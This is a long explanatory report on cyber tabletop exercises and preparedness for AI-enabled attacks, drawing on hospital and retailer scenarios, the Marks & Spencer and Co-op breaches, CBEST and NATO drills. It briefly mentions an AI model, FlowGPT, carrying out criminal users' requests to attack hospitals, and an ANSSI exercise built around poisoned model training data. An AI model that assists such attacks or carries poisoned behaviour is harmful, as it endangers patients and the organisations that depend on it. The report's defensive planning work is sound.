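FlowGPT fits neither definition well, because the model isn't the victim and it does what its criminal users ask. A hospital they attacked would report an ordinary cyberattack, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. The developer might see similar requests from a hundred accounts and recognise the pattern, but neither definition clearly requires it to warn anyone. Governments that want such warnings will need to ask for them separately.

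Companies also want legal protection before they share what they know. In the United States, much of that protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits their liability for sharing information about threats. The law has lapsed twice, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep a renewal to 2035 in the annual defence bill.

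A newer channel, Gold Eagle, depends on the same law. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes how AI companies, infrastructure operators and government engineers use it to coordinate the checking and repair of software flaws. It could put the right people in touch during a crisis. The White House declined to name the companies involved, so a hospital would have to ask its suppliers whether they take part.

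CISA's position has weakened. In May, a source told Axios that the agency was short of resources and leadership (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that by November the White House had left CISA out of public discussion of a new AI task force. The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes does not report any new rule or protection resulting from the meeting.

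A separate AI information-sharing centre, which the White House ordered in 2025, still had no completion date in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Jen Easterly, who led CISA at the time of the 2024 exercise, writes in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* that its work with AI companies lacked "cadence and consequence". She wants a new council to send a weekly assessment to one senior person at the White House. While these channels are still changing, an American organisation whose 2025 plan names a government contact should call to check that the person still has the job.

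### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies have disclosed little about their own crisis exercises. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

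OpenAI told Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Its statement did not say who takes part, how often the exercises happen, or what the company has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment, which does not indicate whether it runs such exercises. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes that other businesses also run continuity exercises.

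Axios reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, whose laws after a catastrophe could decide the companies' future. A hospital would care more about whether its supplier had practised warning customers in the middle of the night. The hospital can ask when the supplier last practised this and whether any customers took part.

Some AI companies also join government exercises. In April, executives from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies spent half a day at the Pentagon on a scenario in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* says the aim was to find existing AI tools that could help the Army. The exercise addressed a different problem from a developer's own model causing the damage.

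ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), from France's cyber security agency, sets out an exercise that is closer to what customers need. It was for a Paris summit in February 2025, and its fictional organisations include an AI supplier, an airport and a financial firm. Before the exercise begins, attackers have poisoned the data used to train a model, so the customers have to deal with a fault that started at their supplier. A company could adapt this exercise by inviting its real supplier to play itself.

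### A hospital's own threshold

Suppose an American hospital uses an AI service from FlowGPT's developer to draft discharge letters, and another company's software to give technicians remote access to its scanners. It can't set the national threshold for a crisis, but it can write its own. The conditions should be ones that the night manager can check without knowing who is attacking or whether they are using AI:

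> The night manager declares a crisis if any two of these are true: staff have had no access to patient records for 30 minutes; a supplier with access to clinical systems confirms a break-in; a neighbouring hospital is turning ambulances away because of a cyberattack. The hospital then calls in extra staff and starts using paper records. The declaration ends after four hours unless the chief executive or a deputy renews it.

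The time limit makes an early declaration easier to forgive. To test the rule's wording, the facilitator can separately give two managers the same borderline case, in which records have been down for 25 minutes and a supplier says it is "looking into reports". If only one declares a crisis, the rule needs to be clearer. The retailer could write a similar rule based on lost sales and the number of affected suppliers.

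The hospital also needs a printed list of contacts at CISA, the FBI and both suppliers. A salesperson's number isn't enough for a night-time emergency, so somebody should try each number after hours and record who answered. The list can include questions for the AI supplier: whether anyone else has used the hospital's account, since when, and at what time the supplier will call back. The hospital's lawyer should decide in advance what staff may share if the 2015 law has lapsed.

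### Working with incomplete advice

A 90-minute exercise can follow RAND's two turns, with the first on Monday and the second on Thursday.

| When | What the hospital knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The news reports that criminals are using FlowGPT to attack hospitals. This hospital's systems are working | Does this meet the threshold? If not, who watches for changes? |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | A neighbouring hospital is turning ambulances away. The government advises hospitals to "stay vigilant" | Which systems could staff disconnect now without harming patients? |
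| Monday, noon | FlowGPT's developer says its letter-drafting service is safe. The government hasn't commented | Keep using the service? |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | An open-weight model with the same abilities is available, and officials no longer expect the attacks to ease by the weekend | How long can the hospital run a reduced service? |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | New official advice names the remote-access software that the hospital uses for its scanners | Switch it off and delay some scans? Who decides? |

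At noon on Monday, the group can't check the developer's assurance, but it may not need to. Doctors can write their own letters for a few days, so suspending the service would cause little disruption even if it is safe. The decision about the scanners is harder, because a delayed scan can harm a patient. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon Web Services customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without stopping essential work, and what they would lose by doing nothing. A radiologist should help answer both questions for the scanners.

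Someone should record the assumptions behind each decision and when the group will review it. When better advice arrives a few days later, the group can see which decisions to revisit.

Thursday's first inject tests how long the hospital can keep going. Suppose paper records require 18 extra shifts a day, and the 20 employees who know the paper system can each work five shifts a week. Their 100 shifts would run out on the sixth day. If the hospital switched to paper on Monday, it would be short of staff on Saturday, the day officials had originally predicted relief. It could train more staff, or reduce the service further on Thursday to make the shifts last.

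The second option requires the hospital to know the minimum service it must keep running. In October, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged infrastructure operators to identify that minimum and their most critical systems. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*, the agency is preparing a tabletop programme on isolating systems and restoring operations, but Andersen gave no launch date. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm serving US intelligence agencies, has designed a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system, which a hospital can look at if it wants a shorter start.

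## Whether exercises improve real responses

Every exercise planned so far, from the retailer's half-day to the hospital's 90 minutes, takes people away from other work on the assumption that they will respond better to a real attack. To test that assumption properly, researchers would have to compare organisations that rehearsed with similar ones that didn't, after both had been attacked. They more often study what happens during an exercise, which they can record.

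### What predicts success inside an exercise

Borchers and colleagues studied 76 people in 23 teams to learn what separates teams that complete an exercise's tasks from teams that don't. Some were computing students at a Czech university, who did four exercises during a course on incident response. The others were university students, vocational school pupils and teachers, who did one exercise at an event in Estonia. The tasks included blocking a suspicious address and advising an employee whose computer had been attacked.

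Three people read the teams' emails and rated them on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that teachers use to classify thinking, from remembering a fact to creating something new. "Thanks for the info" ranks at the bottom, and a request to draft a public statement ranks at the top. For each task, the researchers then compared the highest level in a team's emails with the level the task required.

Teams did better when the two levels matched. Each step of mismatch, up to two, cut the odds of completing the task by about 35%. For example, a team with a 70% chance when the emails matched would have about a 60% chance with one step of mismatch and 50% with two. The level of the emails made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for the mismatch.

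The effect is real but small, with mismatch explaining only about 4% of the variation in results. The researchers also counted a task with no emails as the worst mismatch. A team that ran out of time before reaching a task would count as both mismatched and unsuccessful, which could exaggerate the link. Simple tasks that teams completed without email would make the link look weaker.

In a second analysis, software predicted success from the wording of the emails and the platform's records, including how long teams took to reply. Given one completed task and one failed task, the best version rated the completed one higher about 80% of the time. A version using only the Bloom ratings did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Most of the strongest predictors were numerical summaries of wording that people can't interpret, so the software might alert a facilitator that a team is in trouble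 but couldn't show what to teach the team.

Borchers and colleagues recommend helping teams reason at the level a task requires, rather than making the injects more complicated. If the lawyer in the retailer's exercise is asked about telling the regulator and replies that she has noted the question, the facilitator should press her for a judgement before introducing another problem.

The results are correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. More capable teams may both write better emails and complete more tasks. If so, coaching people on their emails would achieve little.

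Completing tasks in an exercise also differs from stopping an attacker. The designers decide which actions count as success, and a team that has learned how the platform works may score higher next time without getting better at security. A 90-minute exercise also doesn't reproduce the exhaustion of working for two days without sleep or the fear of losing a job over a mistake. The study ended when the exercises did, so it can't establish whether the best teams would later handle a real intrusion better.

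### Learning happens in the debrief

Two of the same researchers helped to draw 24 lessons from a longer series of 25 exercises, held between October 2024 and March 2026 with 743 participants (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*). The participant total probably counts many students more than once, because four of the exercise types belonged to the same course and had almost identical attendance. The lessons come from participants' questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, so they are experienced teachers' judgements rather than measured effects.

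People learn mainly in the discussion after the exercise (the hotwash), when they compare decisions and find out why some worked. Participants consistently wanted more time for this than the schedule allowed. Without that discussion, they may leave with a memorable experience but no checklist or next step. The retailer's half-day plan sets aside 45 minutes for the hotwash. If the morning overruns, the facilitator should drop an inject rather than shorten the hotwash.

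Vykopal and colleagues found that teams of three worked best. Pairs sometimes had too few differing views, and some people in larger teams stopped contributing. The retailer's exercise has seven participants, so the facilitator could split them into smaller groups for the hardest decision and see whether the groups disagree.

Software made exercises easier to run, but an inexperienced facilitator might follow the screen and not notice that a quiet team was stuck. Fully automated exercises can reach hundreds of people at times that suit them, but they have no facilitator to lead the debrief. If an employer buys one for all its staff, many may take part but miss most of the learning.

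### What insurance claims could show

Insurers can see what happens after an exercise better than teachers can, because an insurer can ask applicants whether they rehearse and then check which of them later make a claim. If those that rehearse make fewer claims, the exercises may not be the reason, because well-run companies probably rehearse more and also patch faster, keep better backups and hire more staff.

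Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, half of them well run. Each year 5% of the well-run companies and 15% of the others make a claim, and rehearsing makes no difference to either rate.

| | Companies that rehearse | Their claims | Companies that don't | Their claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Poorly run | 100 | 15 | 400 | 60 |
| **All** | **500** | **35 (7%)** | **500** | **65 (13%)** |

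In this example, rehearsing has no effect, yet it appears to cut claims almost in half. The insurer could reduce the error by comparing companies with similar patching speeds and backups. But an application form won't capture everything that matters, such as whether the chief executive listens to the CISO. Companies that answer "yes, we rehearse" could also mean anything from an hour's discussion to a two-day drill.

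The error can also make rehearsing look harmful. Some companies start rehearsing only after an attack, and Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer (M&S), told MPs that one attack makes another more likely. If he is right, companies that rehearse could suffer more attacks simply because some of them are recent victims.

Insurance claims would also leave out much of what happened to M&S and the Co-op, two British retailers attacked in April 2025. M&S chose to bear smaller losses itself and insure against catastrophic ones, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), so its minor incidents might never reach an insurer. It expected its claim for the April attack to take 18 months, and by then the figures would reflect a much older generation of AI. The Co-op had no specific cyberattack insurance, according to Beyond the Vote. Some attacks don't even appear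 in official records. Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025) reports that Norman believed two large British companies had suffered major attacks in four months without reporting them.

Studies of breach costs have the same difficulty separating the effects of rehearsal from those of good management. They also tend to omit attacks that a well-prepared team stopped before they became breaches, which could make rehearsal look less valuable than it is.

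A large company could produce better evidence by running its own trial. Suppose a chain has 40 warehouses, each with its own night team. It could randomly choose 20 to rehearse in spring and have the rest rehearse in autumn. In summer, it would run the same unannounced drill at all 40 and compare how long each took to disconnect a compromised system. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them would be hard to explain by better management alone. The trial would still measure performance in a drill rather than in a real attack.

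### Marks & Spencer and the Co-op

Both retailers had rehearsed before attackers got in by impersonating someone. Executives from both described the results to MPs on the same day in July 2025.

At the Co-op, the attackers got an employee's account reset by answering the employee's security questions. About an hour later, on Friday 25 April, they began misusing the account. Automated defences restricted it and alerted staff within minutes, and the security team spent the next day locking accounts. On Sunday the company restricted remote access and called in forensic specialists it already had under contract.

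The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to connect to the attackers' website, a step that can lead to ransomware. Staff blocked the connection, then stopped all communication in that part of the network while they rebuilt about 40 important systems. The Co-op restored service after about two weeks. The attackers had copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, but the shops, payments and online sales kept running.

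Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that its leaders had war-gamed "this precise scenario". Board members knew which role each would take, and he said this "definitely paid dividends". Dominic Kendal-Ward, the general counsel, said the most useful preparation had been the rules for making decisions under pressure, because nobody can predict which systems an attack will affect. This supports giving the retailer's night lead written authority, which would help in many attacks besides the one in the script.

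The Co-op's fallback procedures worked less well. Its depots had paper systems ready but operated much less efficiently with them, and Kendal-Ward said the important point was how often a company tests such systems.

M&S's experience was worse. The attackers got in on 17 April, and the company discovered them two days later, on the Saturday of the Easter weekend. Its crisis team met at 10 that night. M&S suspended online shopping for nearly seven weeks, Claims Journal reports, and expected to spend months rebuilding systems.

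Norman told the MPs that the previous year's simulation, and tests in which hired attackers tried to break in, "were as nothing compared with what happens". ICAEW's *Retail attacks put cyber security in the spotlight* reports a more positive view from M&S's chief executive, Stuart Machin, who said the simulation had helped the company act immediately and know whom to call.

Both men could be right. Knowing whom to call helps on the first night of an attack, and people can practise it in an afternoon. The months of rebuilding are much harder to rehearse, though a company can practise parts of them. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised others to make sure they can run their business on pen and paper. M&S could test this by running one warehouse that way for a day and counting how many orders leave on time.

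Both companies had rehearsed, so rehearsal alone can't explain why the Co-op recovered faster. The Co-op noticed the misuse within minutes, while M&S took two days to discover the intrusion. The Co-op had also separated its online and payment systems from the part of the network under attack. M&S's mixture of old and new systems was harder to separate. These differences probably mattered more than the exercises, and the attacks may not have been equally severe.

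The witnesses also had reputations to protect. Elsey had reason to say that the Co-op's preparation worked. Norman may have preferred to believe that no exercise could have prepared M&S, because that makes its preparation look less inadequate. Their accounts are still useful as evidence of particular effects, such as board members knowing their roles, but less so as evidence of whether the exercises worked overall.

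Weak evidence may be enough to justify a cheap measure. Norman estimated that M&S lost about £10 million in profit for each week it couldn't sell online. For a company of that size, an exercise costing £100,000 would pay for itself if it had a 1% chance of preventing one such week. This reasoning doesn't justify running an exercise instead of separating important systems, because separation probably did more than exercises to keep the Co-op trading.

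### What live tests find

British financial firms have reported that active, sustained participation by senior managers in exercises materially improved decisions, communication and confidence during live incidents, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The FCA published these reports in April 2026 in a summary of the previous year's discussions in its Cyber Coordination Group, which brings together up to 140 firms.

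This evidence is more useful to a board than a student team's score because it concerns real incidents. But it consists of what firms concluded in discussion, and companies whose executives attend every exercise may also fund security properly, which could itself improve their response. Confidence is a poor substitute for measured performance, which is missing both here and from the published results of Quantum Dawn VIII.

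The firms also found that robust tests, particularly on live systems or isolated copies, revealed operational details that tabletop exercises missed. In a live test, the retailer's engineers might find that the backup password is stored on the server they are trying to restore. The firms recommended including important suppliers in these tests, since a supplier may have other priorities in a crisis.

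The Bank of England and its fellow regulators go further with CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks on major financial institutions' live systems. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes the 2025 results. Testers found staff with more access than they needed, passwords in plain text and systems without security updates. They also found employees whom an attacker could trick into revealing passwords or login codes.

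A discussion would miss most of these faults, because participants can only mention weaknesses they know about. A live attack test misses other things, particularly the decisions that executives make outside the security team.

| What the company wants to know | Tabletop exercise | Live attack test such as CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Who may shut down the sales system? | Participants must name someone | The answer emerges only if the test gets that far |
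| Can an intruder find a usable password? | Only if a participant already knows | Testers look for one and try it |
| Would staff notice the intruder? | Participants estimate | Testers can record when staff noticed |
| What would the company tell customers? | Executives practise deciding | Usually outside the test |
| Could the test disrupt business? | It takes up staff time | It could cause an outage, so testers need agreed limits |

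The available evidence doesn't show whether British banks are safer than American ones, whose regulators encourage tabletops but run no equivalent of CBEST. The British report doesn't identify individual banks' results, and there are no matching American results. The British regulators also wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, which suggests that banks don't always fix the faults found in one year by the next. They warned that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place.

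IBM proposes combining the two methods. Its testers look for a route into a client's systems, and their findings become the scenario for a crisis exercise that includes both technical staff and executives. IBM sells this service, but a company can do the same with any competent tester's report. If a tester reached the retailer's customer data through the payroll software, the facilitator can start the exercise from that breach, and participants can't object that the attack would never work.

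### NATO exercises with and without AI

NATO's two autumn exercises took different approaches to AI. In Cyber Coalition, teams defended simulated versions of their own countries. Alan Sewell, a planner, told The Irish Times that the exercise didn't currently use AI. The planners had security and ethical concerns about it. In the same week, a senior NATO official warned that the time between an attacker finding a flaw and exploiting it could shrink to minutes. The teams practised working across borders and with civilian organisations, including Ireland's electricity company, but perhaps more slowly than a real attack would require.

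Crossed Swords, an exercise run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, used AI agents. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part from 2 to 6 November. The organisers used the agents and OpenAI's Daybreak programme in training for offensive operations, according to *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated agents under human oversight.

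American participants had already used AI-driven tools at Crossed Swords a year earlier (DVIDS, *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners*, 2026). Dall and Hladky, who directed that exercise, concluded in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025) that AI could do hours of work in seconds but that experts had to check the output.

Comparing the two exercises' results wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because the exercises trained people for different jobs. Directing an AI agent in an attack is also a different skill from defending against one. The retailer needs to practice defense, so it would learn more by giving the same team the same incident at two speeds.

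Running an exercise at realistic speed exposes delays. The retailer's 20-minute target leaves only five minutes for the decision, because the shutdown itself takes 15. In an ordinary tabletop, the group might discuss the shutdown for 20 minutes and be satisfied with a sensible conclusion, even though the intruder would already have the data. With a clock running, everyone can see that the company missed its target.

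An attacker that reacts to the defenders can exploit their choices, which a clock can't do. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a war game about Taiwan in which an AI agent played the attacker. Each defensive choice revealed what the players most wanted to protect, and the agent could then move towards something they had left exposed. A fixed script can do this only if its writer guesses the players' choices in advance.

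Time pressure limits what participants learn. A participant with five minutes to decide can't explain the reasoning behind a choice, and a facilitator who keeps the clock running can't stop to explore a disagreement. Too much time pressure may also teach people to shut systems down on weak evidence. An attacker that adapts makes scores harder to compare, since two teams may face quite different attacks and a better score may only reflect an easier attack.

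The retailer could therefore run its incident slowly the first time, with pauses for discussion, and at full speed a few weeks later. It should use a fixed script when it wants to compare a session's score with an earlier one, and use an adaptive attacker only in sessions meant to find surprises.

Large exercises also need many assessors. According to NTSA, a US training and simulation association, assessing an exercise such as NATO's Steadfast Deterrence takes 200 to 250 people, or roughly one for every 20 of the 4,800 personnel in the 2025 edition. One speaker thought AI could reduce the number of assessors to 20 or 30, though he still considered human judgement necessary. The retailer has only seven participants and can manage with one data collector and a stopwatch.

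### A score that fits on one page

Donohue's complaint about security teams playing Dungeons and Dragons applies to any exercise that ends with everyone agreeing it was useful. He told Hurley that most people make this mistake by running a tabletop because they heard it was a good idea. He recommends a game himself, Backdoors and Breaches, so he doesn't object to games as such.

Scoring an exercise is harder than marking a test, because a team can solve the same problem in several ways. In *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026) note that tabletops have no standard scoring framework and that participants may wait days or weeks for feedback, by which time they may have forgotten what they did. The researchers' own study used a simple script that gave two points for an important task, one for a secondary task and none for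 a missed one. Judging the quality of a team's writing was harder to automate. Assessments by the AI model GPT-4o often differed from the instructors', while the newer GPT-5.2 made considerably smaller errors.

A company can avoid most of this difficulty by using a few measures that require little judgement. The retailer could track three, shown here with invented results from March and September.

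| Measure | How to measure it | March | September | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | From a confirmed intrusion to an order from someone with written authority | 22 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recovery time | From the start of a rebuild on clean equipment to the first correct test order | 30 hours | 19 hours | 12 hours |
| Confirmed fixes | Fixes that passed a repeat test, out of all those agreed in March | None due | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

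The decision time is the slowest of three night drills with different staff, because an attacker needs only one slow night. At least one further drill should be a false alarm in which the right decision is to leave the system running. The CISO should report any needless shutdown next to the decision time, because otherwise the night lead could get a perfect score by immediately switching everything off.

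Recovery time has to be measured in a live test. The improvement from 30 hours to 19 would save about £137,500 in online sales in a real outage, at the retailer's average of £12,500 an hour. The board can compare that figure with the cost of the faster rebuild.

Confirmed fixes must be counted as a share of all repairs, including those that owners abandoned or postponed. Suppose the owners reported 10 of the 12 repairs as complete by September, but three of those failed the repeat test. One might be a deputy's phone number that someone added to the plan without checking that it worked. A report that counted completed tasks would show 10, and the board would think the company was better prepared than it was.

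The CISO shouldn't combine the three results into a single grade, because a quick decision could then hide a slow rebuild. Small changes also mean little, since a decision might take six minutes in one drill and eight in the next only because different people were on duty. The September drills should use a different scenario from the March ones, so that staff can't improve just by remembering the answer.

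The retailer can record the same three measures during real incidents, including minor ones. A handful of incidents a year won't prove that exercises work, but they can show that a drill is too easy. If staff give the order within six minutes in every drill but take 40 minutes in a real intrusion, the CISO should find out what the drill left out and add it before the next one.
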